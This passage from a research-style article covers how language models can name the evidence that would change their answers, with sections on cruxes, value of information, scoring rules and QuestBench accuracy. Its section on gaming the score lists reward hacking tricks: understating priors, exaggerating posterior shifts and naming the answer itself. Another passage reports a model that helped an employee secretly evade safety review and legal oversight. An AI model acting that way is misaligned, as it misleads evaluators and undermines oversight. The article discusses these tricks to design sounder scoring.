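# Training language models to say what evidence would change their answer

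## What it means to name the evidence that would change an answer

A language model that is unsure of an answer can give a probability and also state what would change the answer. This could be a detail the user left out, an event in the world, or a phrase in the prompt that is steering the model's output. Most of the research that directly tests such statements dates from 2025 and 2026, but it draws on ideas about the value of information that statisticians and decision theorists developed in the 1950s and 1960s.

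Suppose the buyer for a small shop asks a model whether a shipment will arrive late. The prompt includes old emails, one containing the line "this supplier is always late". The model estimates a 40% chance that the shipment will be late and advises the buyer to order spare stock. It could then ask which shipment the buyer means, since two are on the way. It could say that learning whether the ship missed its sailing would change its estimate a lot. Or it could say that deleting the line about the supplier would reverse its advice.

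The buyer can say which shipment is meant, and port records show whether the ship sailed. The only way to check whether the advice reverses is to rerun the model on the edited prompt.

### A question, a fact and an edit

"Which shipment does the buyer mean?" is a clarifying question. The purpose of such a question is to get a fact that the prompt lacks and that anyone would need in order to answer, or to learn which meaning the user intended. Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Clarify When Necessary*, give the example of a user who asks who wins at the end of Friday Night Lights, which is a book, a film and a television series. Some ambiguities don't warrant a question, such as "She's from Boston", which could refer to Boston, Georgia, but almost never does.

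A useful clarification must single out one answer and keep the question's original meaning. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) sets out these conditions using the question of who voiced the snake in The Jungle Book. To single out one answer, a clarification has to specify an adaptation, such as the 1967 animated film. Asking who voiced Mowgli in the 1967 film is clear, but it doesn't help because it changes the meaning of the original question.

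Whether the ship missed its sailing is a crux, meaning a sub-question whose answer would change the conclusion. The 40% is the model's prior, the probability it gives before seeing the evidence. The posterior is the probability it gives afterwards, perhaps 90% if the ship missed its sailing and 15% if it left on time. If the chance of a missed sailing is one in three, the weighted average of the two posteriors is 40%, as it must be if the model is consistent. Cruxes vary in quality. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao et al., 2026) considers the question of whether the United States will enter a recession within two years. A decent crux is whether investment in AI data centers will plateau or contract in the next six months, because that is a concrete event with an economic link to the outcome. Whether the economy will "show signs of weakness" sounds relevant but is a poor crux, because nobody could say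 when it had been resolved.

The remark about deleting the supplier line is a prediction about the model itself. It predicts the result of a counterfactual edit, which is a change made to the prompt to see whether the output changes. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applies such edits to odd behavior found in real conversations. In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script, and the model misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's two parameters were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b" without changing the arithmetic, the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses. An explanation that mentions the parameter names therefore passes a test called counterfactual simulatability, because it lets an observer predict what the model will do on an edited prompt.

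That case also shows that what influences a model's answer can differ from what makes the answer correct. Parameter names have no bearing on what a function returns, yet they largely determined what Gemma wrote. The supplier line is a milder example. An exasperated remark in an old email is weak evidence of lateness, so it should shift the forecast a little, but advice that depends on it is poorly supported. If the model accurately reports that deleting the line would reverse its advice, the buyer learns how far to trust the advice but nothing new about the ship.

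The reverse also happens, when a fact settles the question but the model doesn't change its answer. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, used 1,244 test items in which the prompt gives a familiar word a new meaning that determines the right answer. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash followed the new meaning on only 63.0% of the items, while OpenAI's GPT-6-astra followed it on 99.8%. Whether a decisive fact changes the answer therefore depends heavily on the model. The answer to a clarifying question can also fail to change a forecast. If both of the buyer's shipments are on the same ship, learning which one the buyer means will probably leave the forecast at 40%.

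Researchers use the word "crux" in both senses. Dai and colleagues judge a crux by how far resolving it shifts beliefs about the outcome, as measured by prediction market prices. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) instead defines a crux as a sub-question on which a model's rollouts disagree and whose answer could have changed the conclusion. A rollout is one complete response sampled from the model, including its reasoning, and because sampling involves chance, rollouts on the same prompt can reach somewhat different conclusions. For example, Frontier Airlines' cash position matters to whether the airline would file for bankruptcy, but if every rollout took the same view of the cash, it would not count as a crux of the model's reasoning.

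### Noticing, naming and responding

To make good use of statements about what evidence would change its answer, a model has to notice that it lacks evidence, name what it lacks, and change its answer correctly when the evidence arrives. A model can have one of these abilities without the others. In 2023, Zhang and Choi similarly divided the task of asking clarifying questions into when to ask, what to ask, and how to respond to the reply.

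GPT-6-astra applies a new definition almost perfectly when the prompt contains one, but it often fails to detect that a definition is missing. When Wu and Xiao withheld the definitions from a set of questions built on an invented vocabulary, it got 36.5% of the questions about redefined common words wrong, compared with 4.2% for words used in their usual sense. The contract clauses they tested show why a missing definition is hard to detect. One distribution agreement uses "Trademarks" to mean only the names in an exhibit, but nothing in the clause requiring the distributor to report misuse suggests that narrow meaning.

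The usual warning signs don't help much either. Wu and Xiao tested whether DeepSeek V4 Flash's stated confidence, or disagreement among ten repeated answers, could separate its wrong answers from its right ones. They scored each signal by AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. On redefined common words, disagreement scored 0.56 and stated confidence scored 0.46.

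Some models detect that information is missing and answer anyway. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models problems with a premise removed and had another model check their written reasoning for signs that they had detected the omission. After some training on such problems, a Qwen3 reasoning model recognized that information was missing in 77.8% of cases but declined to answer in only 63.6%. When it detected the omission but still answered, it typically made up a premise and carried on. A test that looks only at final answers would wrongly count those cases as failures to detect the omission.

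Naming the evidence is harder to isolate, because a model can produce a plausible list of relevant factors for almost any question. Naming a missing fact also differs from supplying it. When Wu and Xiao let DeepSeek V4 Flash write its own explanation of each unfamiliar usage, accuracy rose only from 69.9% to 70.8%. Giving it the actual definition raised accuracy to 96.6%. A model in that position should say which definition it needs instead of guessing.

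Zhang and Choi's results suggest that language models a few years ago were unreliable at responding to new evidence. They tested models on deliberately ambiguous English sentences with two possible French translations, where picking at random gives 50%. When the prompt included a clarifying question and its answer, GPT-3 rose to 85.8%, while the smallest Llama 2 model dropped to 46.6%.

### Why people want such statements

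The simplest motive is that models write too much to check. Reber and colleagues describe a coding agent that skips every input that crashes its program, on the unstated assumption that those inputs don't matter. The researcher who has to accept or reject the change could read all of the agent's output, but it would be quicker to learn that the decision depends on whether the skipped inputs matter, and then look at a few. Similarly, it is easier for the buyer to call the port once than to check a page of reasoning about shipping delays.

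Timing matters too. Reber and colleagues point out that cruxes named in advance show what to find out before deciding, so an agent could look something up or ask its user before starting work. Dai and colleagues make a similar case for experts and officials who face long-range questions and can't follow every signal that might be relevant.

In *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025) criticize most work on uncertainty in language models for treating it as grounds for accepting or rejecting an answer. Rejecting an answer avoids an error but gives the user nothing to use. They prefer systems that identify the source of the uncertainty and then ask, search or reword the input accordingly. This seems right for the buyer, who can't do much with "I'm not certain" but could act on "find out whether the ship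 sailed". The approach assumes that the model can tell one source of uncertainty from another.

Statements about which prompt edits would change a model's answer help the people who oversee the model. Karvonen and colleagues found a model that had helped an employee secretly get around safety review and legal oversight, and traced the behavior to a line in its instructions telling it to be "direct, honest, and bold". Whoever wrote that line presumably did not intend this effect.

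### Where the idea comes from

Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, asked how much a scientist learns from an experiment. The answer depends on what the scientist believed beforehand, so the measure starts from a prior. It builds on Claude Shannon's information theory, in which entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For a yes/no question with probability p, the entropy is

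H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Entropy is one bit at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. The buyer's 40% forecast has 0.97 bits, close to the maximum. News of a missed sailing would raise the forecast to 90% and leave 0.47 bits, while news of an on-time departure would leave 0.61. On this view, an experiment is worth doing if it is expected to remove a lot of entropy. The average reduction is called the expected information gain, and it is used to choose questions as well as experiments. Lindley said explicitly that the aim was knowledge about the world rather than decisions.

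Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) returned to valuing information by its effect on decisions. In its example, a construction company must submit a sealed bid for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder. The most the company should pay to learn the lowest rival bid beforehand is the profit it can expect if it bids with that knowledge minus the profit it can expect without it. Information that would leave the bid unchanged is worth nothing. The shipment example shows how far this value can differ from Lindley's measure. The buyer already plans to order spare stock, so news of a missed sailing would only confirm the order. The news is valuable to the buyer only because the ship may have left on time, in which case the order can be canceled, whereas entropy falls either way. "Value of information" now refers to both the bits of uncertainty removed and the improvement in decisions.

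The word "crux" has a different origin. *Double Crux* (Sabien, 2017), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a technique for handling disagreements that the Center for Applied Rationality taught in its workshops. Two people who disagree about a claim look for a second claim they also disagree about, such that either of them would change their mind about the first if they changed their mind about the second. In an argument about school uniforms, the second claim might be that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge one another by their clothes. Sabien remarks that the technique's use will be clear to anyone who has sat through ten minutes of proof for a point that could never have changed their mind.

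Sabien's crux is all or nothing, at least in the ideal case. Sabien allows that someone might instead have eight partial cruxes, any five of which would be enough to change their mind. Probabilities describe that case more naturally. The technique also assumes that people are well placed to know what their own beliefs rest on. That assumption applies poorly to language models, which Reber and colleagues found are bad at predicting their own cruxes.

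Nguyen-Hien and colleagues apply Lindley's framework to language models by treating any text added to a prompt as an experiment. The text might be a user's clarification, a different wording of the instructions or a few worked examples. Its information gain is the amount by which it reduces uncertainty in the model's output. Work across much of the field can therefore be compared on one scale. But a misleading cue can reduce this uncertainty as effectively as a relevant fact.

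### Honest probabilities and rewards

This arithmetic assumes that the model's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 40% of the shipments to which it gives a 40% chance of arriving late do arrive late. Its conditional claims must be calibrated too. If it predicts that a missed sailing would raise the probability to 90%, then about 90% of comparable shipments that miss their sailing should arrive late. Otherwise, a model could make any fact look decisive by exaggerating how much that fact would change the probability.

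Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its true belief, so it has no incentive to exaggerate. The most common example is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster that believes an event is 40% likely and says so has an expected score of 0.24. Stating 20% to sound more confident worsens its expected score to 0.28. On the questions in CruxBench, the median market price scored 0.116 and the best model scored 0.195.

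Scores can also be used to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several responses to the same prompt, a program or another model gives each one a number called a reward, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. The main part of the reward designed by Gu and colleagues gives 1 point for declining a problem with a missing premise and 0 for answering it. For a complete problem, it gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for declining. Further terms reward a set format, consistency between the model's verdict and its behavior, and suitable length. None of these terms checks whether the model has identified the right missing premise, so a model could receive the full reward for declining for a mistaken reason.

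## How to score a named piece of evidence

A model names a decisive fact before the answer is known, so a score has to average over the possible answers. Suppose the model again gives a 40% chance that the shipment will be late and names the sailing as the thing to check. This time it gives a 25% chance that the ship missed its sailing. Its estimate of lateness would be 85% if the ship missed its sailing and 25% if the ship left on time. These figures are consistent, because 0.25 × 85% + 0.75 × 25% = 40%.

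In bits, the value of checking is the expected drop in entropy. With p for the prior, q for the chance of a missed sailing, and p₁ and p₀ for the posteriors after a missed and an on-time sailing,

value = H(p) − q H(p₁) − (1 − q) H(p₀).

The prior of 40% has 0.97 bits of entropy. A posterior of 85% has 0.61 bits and one of 25% has 0.81, which average 0.76 when weighted by the probability of each. Checking the sailing therefore reduces entropy by 0.21 bits on average.

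No fact could be worth more than 0.97 bits here, because that is the total uncertainty. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, asked forecasters which events would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and reported each event's value as a percentage of the corresponding maximum. The sailing would score 22%. The adjustment matters for people who start out nearly certain. If someone puts the chance of extinction at one in a million, even learning the answer for certain would be worth almost nothing in bits, because they have so little uncertainty to remove.

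High uncertainty doesn't by itself make a question worth asking. If the 40% came entirely from storms that nobody can forecast yet, the entropy would still be 0.97 bits, but the port records would not reduce it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues find this mistake in Zhang and Choi's work on clarifying questions. Zhang and Choi wanted to estimate how much a clarification would help, but they measured the total entropy of the model's answers across imagined clarifications, without subtracting the entropy that would remain once the user had replied.

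### Scoring the branch that happened

The ship either missed its sailing or it didn't, so the buyer sees only one of the two posteriors. Dai and colleagues conclude that nobody can recover the value of a single crux from one observed outcome. But researchers can estimate the average value over many cruxes if they give each crux a score whose expected value equals its value of information. Statisticians call such a score unbiased, and at least three scores meet this condition.

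The simplest is the drop in entropy from the prior to the posterior that actually came about. Another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the belief has moved. For a prior p and a realized posterior p′, it is

KL = p′ log₂(p′/p) + (1 − p′) log₂((1 − p′)/(1 − p)).

The log-ratio requires more patience. It waits until the shipment has arrived, on time or late, and then takes log₂ of the posterior probability of the true outcome divided by its prior probability. It is positive if the evidence pointed the right way and negative if it misled. The four possible histories of the shipment give these scores, in bits:

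| What happens | Chance | Entropy drop | KL divergence | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed sailing, late | 21.25% | 0.36 | 0.62 | 1.09 |
| Missed sailing, on time | 3.75% | 0.36 | 0.62 | −2.00 |
| Sailed, late | 18.75% | 0.16 | 0.07 | −0.68 |
| Sailed, on time | 56.25% | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.32 |
| Weighted average | | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The entropy drop averages to 0.21 by definition. For the KL divergence, Dai and colleagues give an identity that explains the match:

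entropy drop = KL + (p′ − p) log₂(p/(1 − p)).

The last term is a constant times the shift in belief, so it averages to zero if the posteriors average to the prior. The log-ratio averages to the KL divergence within each branch. For example, among shipments that miss their sailing, 85% are late and score 1.087, while 15% are on time and score −2, for an average of 0.62.

These results hold only if the prior equals the expected posterior, all the probabilities (including the conditional ones) are calibrated, and the observed branches are representative. For example, a researcher who threw out every on-time sailing because "nothing happened" would get an average KL divergence of 0.62 bits, three times the true value.

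Two scores with the same average can differ widely on individual cases. Dai and colleagues imagine a voter who is 90% sure that a candidate will win, until a scandal cuts that to 50%. The news is informative but leaves the voter less certain, so the entropy drop is −0.53 bits, while the KL divergence is 0.74 bits. Partly for this reason, they chose the KL divergence for their benchmark. They also found that it varied less than the entropy drop in 78 of 121 simulated settings, with the clearest advantage where evidence was weak.

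The shipment is an exception, because its prior is close to 50% and the shifts are large. To estimate the average with a standard error of 0.02 bits, a researcher would need about 20 such shipments with the entropy drop, 140 with the KL divergence and 1,250 with the log-ratio. The log-ratio needs the most shipments, but it is the only one of these scores that depends on what actually happened. The other two give full credit to a confident shift in the wrong direction.

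Bayes' theorem offers another way to read the log-ratio. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) uses it to score a user's reply by how much the reply raises the probability of the user's true goal. The ratio of posterior to prior equals the probability of the reply given the true goal, divided by its overall probability. In the shipment example, about 53% of late shipments involve a missed sailing, compared with 25% of all shipments. The ratio is 2.125, the same as 85% over 40%. A reply that the user would have given regardless of their goal scores zero. The derivation assumes that asking the question doesn't change the user's goal.

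*Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) shows why the score should not be simplified further to reward evidence for being surprising. A log-ratio compares the probabilities of the same thing with and without the evidence, so it averages to the information that the evidence provides about that thing. Surprise is a single negative log-probability, and it averages to entropy. A model rewarded for surprise could ask the buyer to toss a coin, because the result would carry one bit of surprise even though it would provide no information about the ship.

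### What the fact is worth to the buyer

A score in bits doesn't account for what the buyer will do with the answer. Suppose a late shipment costs the buyer 100, and a backup order costing 30 prevents that loss. With no further information, the buyer should order the backup, because 30 is less than the expected loss of 40. If the buyer learns that the ship missed its sailing, the backup is still the better choice. If the ship sailed on time, the expected loss is only 25, so the buyer should skip the backup. The expected cost with the check is 0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 25 = 26.25, which is 3.75 less than without it, so the check would not be worth a port fee of 5.

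If the backup costs 20, the fact is worth nothing, because the buyer would order the backup even after an on-time sailing, when the expected loss is 25. The fact still removes 0.21 bits of uncertainty. It has value to this buyer only if the backup costs between 25 and 85, because outside that range the buyer makes the same choice whatever the answer. Its value peaks at 11.25 when the backup costs 40, the price at which the buyer has no reason to prefer either choice before learning the fact.

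The two measures can rank facts in opposite orders. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the supplier sent the goods by air. The chance of lateness is 2% if it did and 44% if it didn't. Learning which is true is worth 0.07 bits, a third as much as learning about the sailing. But for a buyer who can get a backup for 20, it is worth 1.8, because it is the only one of the two facts that could lead the buyer to cancel the backup order.

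Bits and money are closer in theory than this suggests. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, prove that every valid measure of information is the value of information in some decision problem, and that each has a matching measure of uncertainty whose expected fall equals the information gained. For entropy, the decision problem is that of a forecaster who is paid the logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever happened. The Brier score also has a matching pair of information and uncertainty measures. Knowing about the sailing cuts the buyer's expected Brier score from 0.24 to 0.1725, and the difference of 0.0675 is the average squared shift in the forecast. Dai and colleagues note that the average absolute shift, though easier to picture, is not a measure of this kind.

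An assistant that knows its user's decision can therefore work with that decision directly. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that compares the value of asking with the value of acting immediately. The method reduces to expected information gain if the reward is replaced by the logarithm of the assistant's belief in the user's true goal, asking and acting carry no penalty, and acting reveals nothing. Measuring information in bits seems a sensible default for a forecast that many people will use in different ways, but for the shop's buyer it is a poor substitute for knowing the price of the backup.

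### Strong evidence that will probably never turn up

An older approach rates evidence by its likelihood ratio, meaning how much more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if the other is. A missed sailing is 8.5 times as probable for a late shipment as for a punctual one. This ratio is the right number for updating once the evidence is known, and here it turns odds of 2 to 3 that the shipment is late into odds of 17 to 3, or 85%. But the ratio doesn't depend on how likely the evidence is to turn up. If the ship sank, the shipment would certainly be late, so the ratio is infinite. Yet if the chance of sinking is one in 1,000, asking whether the ship sank gives only 0.0013 bits of information on average.

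*Finding useful questions* (Nelson, 2005) examines Bayesian diagnosticity, which averages the likelihood ratios of a question's possible answers, weighted by each answer's probability. If one ratio is infinite, so is the average, even if that answer is very unlikely. In Nelson's example, 70% of the creatures on an imaginary planet are "gloms" and the rest are "fizos". One glom in 10,000 drinks iced tea, and no fizo does. Asking a creature whether it drinks iced tea settles its species 7 times in 100,000 and provides an average of 0.00004 bits of information. But the question's diagnosticity is infinite, so it ranks above a question about hula hoops that provides 0.88 bits and almost always identifies the species correctly.

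The fault also appears in ordinary settings. Nelson recorded the features of about 500 people walking across a university campus. Asking about hair length would let someone guess a passerby's gender correctly 93% of the time, compared with 59% for asking about a beard. Yet diagnosticity gave the beard question an infinite score, because no woman in the sample had a beard. The measure can also ignore the prior. If 90% of one species and 10% of another have a feature, it gives the same score whether the two species are equally common or one makes up 99.9999% of the population, in which case there is almost nothing left to learn.

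People don't seem to judge questions by diagnosticity. When Nelson asked students to rank four questions about the creatures, none of the 148 who gave usable answers ranked them in the order it implies. Information gain matched 32% of the rankings exactly, and improvement in the chance of guessing right matched another 27%.

When interviewing experts, McCaslin and colleagues asked for events that were at least 10% likely. Their value measure would have penalized less likely events anyway, but the threshold saved them the work of turning those events into precise questions.

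### Facts that only work together

Two facts can be worth more together than the sum of their separate values. Suppose the buyer's goods are equally likely to be on either of two ships, and one of the ships, equally likely to be either, has broken down. Learning only which ship carries the goods, or only which one broke down, leaves the chance of lateness at 50%. Learning both settles whether the goods will be late, so the two facts are worth one bit together, though each is worth zero bits alone.

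Logicians call this pattern exclusive-or. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives a minimal example in which two fair coins land independently and a sensor reports only whether they differ. Neither the sensor's report nor the first coin alone helps predict the second, but together they determine it. Seeing the first coin therefore provides no information about the second before the report arrives, and one bit afterwards.

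Young also derives an identity that accounts for the change. It concerns how much learning the first coin would reduce uncertainty about the second. An observation lowers this amount by the information it gives about the first coin, minus the information it would give about the first coin to someone who already knew the second. For the sensor's report, that is zero minus one bit. The report therefore increases the amount by one bit, because knowing the first coin helps predict the second only once the report is known.

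Scoring facts one at a time would give both of the buyer's questions a zero, so a model that always asked the best single question next would have no reason to ask either. Scoring sets of facts or whole plans of questioning solves this, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten candidate facts form 45 pairs and 120 triples. Nelson points out that planning a sequence of questions also requires knowing how the answers depend on one another, and that most studies of questioning never specify this.

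Joint scoring also shows when facts overlap. The port's records and the carrier's tracking page both show whether the ship sailed, so the two together are worth 0.21 bits, the same as either one alone.

McCaslin and colleagues let experts combine conditions into a single event. Of 25 questions about whether AI systems will do what people intend, 10 joined different themes with "and" or "or", and nobody used exclusive-or. The researchers also asked forecasters about combinations of answers to four questions, to see which answers tended to go together and how much independent information each supplied.

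### How a model could game the score

A model trained to score well may learn to do so without naming useful evidence. The crudest way is to name the answer itself. "Whether the shipment arrives late" removes all 0.97 bits of uncertainty and would top any ranking, but it doesn't help a buyer who has to decide today. Dai and colleagues instruct models not to restate the main question with an earlier deadline or tighter criteria, and to name a different observable event instead. It also helps to require that the evidence be available before the decision, since a fact that arrives later has no value for that decision.

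The same trick works in conversation, where a model can ask the user for the answer. Many experiments use a model to simulate the user, and an overly helpful simulator might reveal everything. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* gives its simulator a reference question that defines what a reply should reveal. This seems a better safeguard than an instruction to the model being scored, because it doesn't depend on that model's compliance.

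Vague evidence is harder to score. A model could claim that "signs of trouble at the port" would shift its answer a lot, and no one could check the claim. If researchers left such questions out of the average, a model could also protect its score by being vague whenever it had no good idea. Dai and colleagues therefore count unresolvable questions as zero in the average. They use a separate model to decide whether a question can be resolved, and instruct it to reject the question if any doubt remains.

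Some questions look precise but still don't work. One model generated a question about whether at least two women would appear on the cover of *TIME* within a given period. Two covers would be enough for a yes, but a no would require checking every issue. McCaslin and colleagues had a team of question writers look for such problems, including cases where a question could resolve as yes even though the event the expert had in mind hadn't happened.

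"More data" is also a vague answer, and sometimes a wrong one, so a useful statement has to specify which data. Young constructs a case in which a hidden bit controls the results at one setting of an experiment and has no effect at another. Any number of observations at the second setting would leave a full bit of uncertainty about the first, but a single observation at the first setting would remove it.

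A model can game the score more subtly by understating its initial confidence. Suppose it is 90% sure that the shipment will be on time but reports 50%. It then names an irrelevant fact, is told that fact, and reports its real belief of 90%. The entropy has apparently fallen by 0.53 bits. The log-ratio also rewards this trick, with an expected value of 0.53 bits. One remedy is to score the prior as well, by adding the logarithm of the probability initially reported for the true outcome. This term exactly cancels the gain from understatement if it has the same weight as the log-ratio, and an honest prior earns the best expected score if the term has more weight.

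A model can also exaggerate how much a piece of evidence would shift its answer. If it believes a missed sailing would raise the probability to 85%, it could claim 99%, which doubles the KL divergence on that branch from 0.62 to 1.24 bits. If the model leaves its other figures unchanged, a consistency check catches the exaggeration because the posteriors average to 43.5% instead of 40%. But the model could pass the check by lowering its other posterior to about 20%.

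The stronger remedy is to score each conditional forecast when its condition comes true. If the ship misses its sailing, the researcher waits for the shipment and scores the 85%. If the ship sails, the researcher scores only the 25% forecast for that case. Honest forecasts still have the best expected score under a proper scoring rule, because the model has to state both numbers before it knows which will be scored, and it can't affect whether the ship sails. If the ship misses its sailing, the exaggerated 99% has an expected log-ratio of 0.23 bits, compared with 0.62 for the honest 85%. The researcher can also score the model's separate 25% forecast that the ship will miss its sailing, so that every number behind the claimed value of information can be tested.

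This takes time, and for rare conditions it takes many cases, because a claim about an event with a 1% chance gets tested about once in a hundred questions. McCaslin and colleagues propose to follow up as their questions begin to resolve in 2030, to see whether forecasters change their views as they said they would. The follow-up would not show whether those changes were right, and nobody will be able to score that soon because the outcome is extinction by 2100.

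### Whose beliefs to measure

Most of these tricks work because the model being scored also supplies the probabilities. Researchers can take the probabilities from another source, but the score then measures something slightly different.

Dai and colleagues score cruxes using prices from a prediction market, where people bet on real events. The model only names the crux, so it can't misstate its prior or exaggerate a shift. The prices also nearly meet the main assumption behind the scores. Across 2,088 resolved cruxes, the average price afterwards stayed within one percentage point of the price before, at every level of probability. But the market doesn't show why a price moved. If other news broke on the same day, a crux that happened to resolve then gets credit for the change. If traders already expected the result, even a decisive fact scores almost nothing when it becomes official. A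 market score therefore rewards naming facts that will be news to traders, which may not be the facts the model or its user needs to learn.

No market exists for questions to a user, so some researchers score them with a reference model, a copy of the model that stays fixed while another copy trains. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) has the reference model give a probability to the correct answer twice, once with the whole conversation and once with only the user's reply deleted. The score is the log-ratio of the two probabilities. The model in training can't raise it by misreporting its own confidence. However, someone has to know the correct answer in advance, and the score can only credit evidence that the reference model can use. A reference model that often ignores new definitions, as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did in Wu and Xiao's tests, would make a decisive definition look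 worthless.

Scoring with a panel of models doesn't require a known answer. *CLAIM* (2026) has several language models answer the user's question, groups answers with the same meaning, and computes the entropy across the groups. It has the models answer again after a simulated reply to each candidate clarifying question, recomputes the entropy, and picks the question that lowers it most. If three of five models gave one answer and two gave another, the entropy would be 0.97 bits. If all five agreed after the reply, the entropy would fall to zero and the question would score 0.97, even if the answer they agreed on was wrong.

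## Naming the missing fact in problems with a known solution

A program can work out which missing fact would settle a logic puzzle or arithmetic problem, so training on these problems avoids the risk of rewarding agreement on a wrong answer. The program can then mark a model's choice of fact right or wrong without estimating probabilities.

Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, built a benchmark of such problems. In their simplest example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the user asks how many she has now. With y for the eggs she has now, x₀ for the eggs she started with and x₁ for the eggs she ate, the problem becomes

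y = x₀ − x₁, with x₁ = 1.

Mathematicians call this a constraint satisfaction problem. It consists of variables, the values each variable may take, constraints that link the variables (here a single equation), the known values, and a target to solve for. Nothing in the problem determines x₀, so the right question is how many eggs Janet had at the start.

A longer problem takes some searching. Suppose the shop's buyer wants to know the total cost of an order and supplies these equations:

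total = goods + delivery
goods = crates × price per crate
crates = 2 × shelves

The buyer adds that there are 6 shelves and that delivery costs 30. Working backward, the total is the delivery charge plus the cost of the goods, which is the number of crates times the price of each. The buyer never mentioned the number of crates, but it follows from the number of shelves and must be 12. The only missing fact is the price per crate. If the buyer replies that a crate costs 10, the total is 12 × 10 + 30 = 150.

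Asking for the number of crates would waste the question, even though that number isn't in the prompt. Asking for the cost of the goods would work as well as asking for the price per crate, so a problem can have more than one right question.

Li and colleagues call a variable sufficient if learning its value, whatever it is, determines the target. Each of their underspecified problems has at least one sufficient variable, so one question is enough. Scoring is much simpler than it was for the shipment, because a right question removes all the uncertainty however the user replies.

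It also excludes facts that are useful only together, such as which ship carries the goods and which ship broke down. Li and colleagues argue that a problem requiring several facts becomes a one-fact problem once the model has asked all but the last question. A model's accuracy on one-fact problems is therefore an upper limit on its accuracy on problems that require several.

The benchmark also leaves out ambiguity. When two shipments are on the way, "Will the shipment be late?" could mean either of two complete problems, each with its own answer. The problem about Janet's eggs has only one reading, but it can't be solved without the missing number.

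### Accuracy on four kinds of puzzle

The arithmetic problems in GSM-Q are grade-school word problems from which human annotators removed one necessary value. GSME-Q contains the same kind of problem written as equations. Most of the problems are small, with an average of 3.5 variables.

Logic-Q has 1,150 problems about an imaginary person called Alice. A typical rule is that if Alice is jittery and strange, then she is stubborn. Each problem gives the model some of her properties, and the model has to find another that would settle whether she is, for example, pleasant. The problems average 38 variables.

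Planning-Q has 7,500 problems about blocks that a robot can stack or put on a table. The model sees only part of the starting arrangement and has to choose the observation that would determine the shortest series of moves to a goal. In some problems every possible arrangement leads to the same shortest plan, so the right choice is "no questions needed".

The model always picks from a list of options, so it can't score by giving a vague answer. In the eggs problem, it also can't name the problem's solution as the missing fact, because the current number of eggs isn't on the list.

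Li and colleagues ran their tests between June 2024 and March 2025. The table gives the models' accuracy without worked examples or an instruction to reason step by step. The last row gives the accuracy of an ordinary search program that follows the constraints up to ten steps.

| | Logic-Q | Planning-Q | GSME-Q (equations) | GSM-Q (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 49.9% | 42.3% | 98.0% | 91.3% |
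| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 37.4% | 47.3% | 96.7% | 84.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.1% | 7.5% | 94.7% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 24.5% | 96.7% | 86.8% |
| Search program | 99.8% | 93.9% | 100% | 100% |

The best models had nearly mastered the arithmetic problems, but none reached 50% on the other two families, Logic-Q and Planning-Q. Most of those scores were still well above chance. Picking options at random without repeats would take about 6 tries on average to find a correct question in Logic-Q and 18 or 19 in Planning-Q. Asking for step-by-step reasoning had mixed effects. On Planning-Q it raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 7.5% to 34.0% and lowered GPT-4o's from 24.5% to 16.4%.

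In Logic-Q, the models' accuracy fell as the chain of rules between the target and the missing property grew longer, as one would expect if they were working backward from the target. In Planning-Q, the length of the chain made almost no difference. Accuracy for several models depended instead on how many guesses a random picker would need, and Li and colleagues suggest that those models were guessing or checking the options one at a time. The models also tended not to choose "not sure" when given that option.

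Li and colleagues tested whether the puzzles were too hard for the models even with nothing missing. They put a missing value back, had the models solve the completed problems, and then counted only the problems for which a model had solved at least one completed version. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking met this condition on 4,273 Planning-Q problems and chose the right question in 53.8% of them, compared with 47.3% of the full set. GPT-4o rose from 24.5% to 33.4%. Both models therefore often failed to identify the missing information even in problems they could solve once they had it.

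On Logic-Q the filter barely changed the results. Gemini's score stayed at 37.4% because it had solved a completed version of every problem. But the filter is a weak test here, because completed Logic-Q problems have true-or-false answers, so guessing would be right half the time, and a model needed to solve only one of several versions to pass. Gemma 2 2B, a very small model, passed on 1,101 of the 1,150 problems and chose the right question in 0.1% of them.

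All of these models are several generations old. In September 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model of that name scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. Puzzles that a simple search program can solve would probably give it little trouble. But *QuestBench* makes the task easier than it would be in practice, because a list of possible questions strongly hints that something may be missing. Without such a hint, GPT-6 Astra often failed to notice missing definitions in Wu and Xiao's tests, so progress in working out which fact is missing is probably weak evidence of progress in noticing that one is missing.

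### Checking a supposed gap against the text

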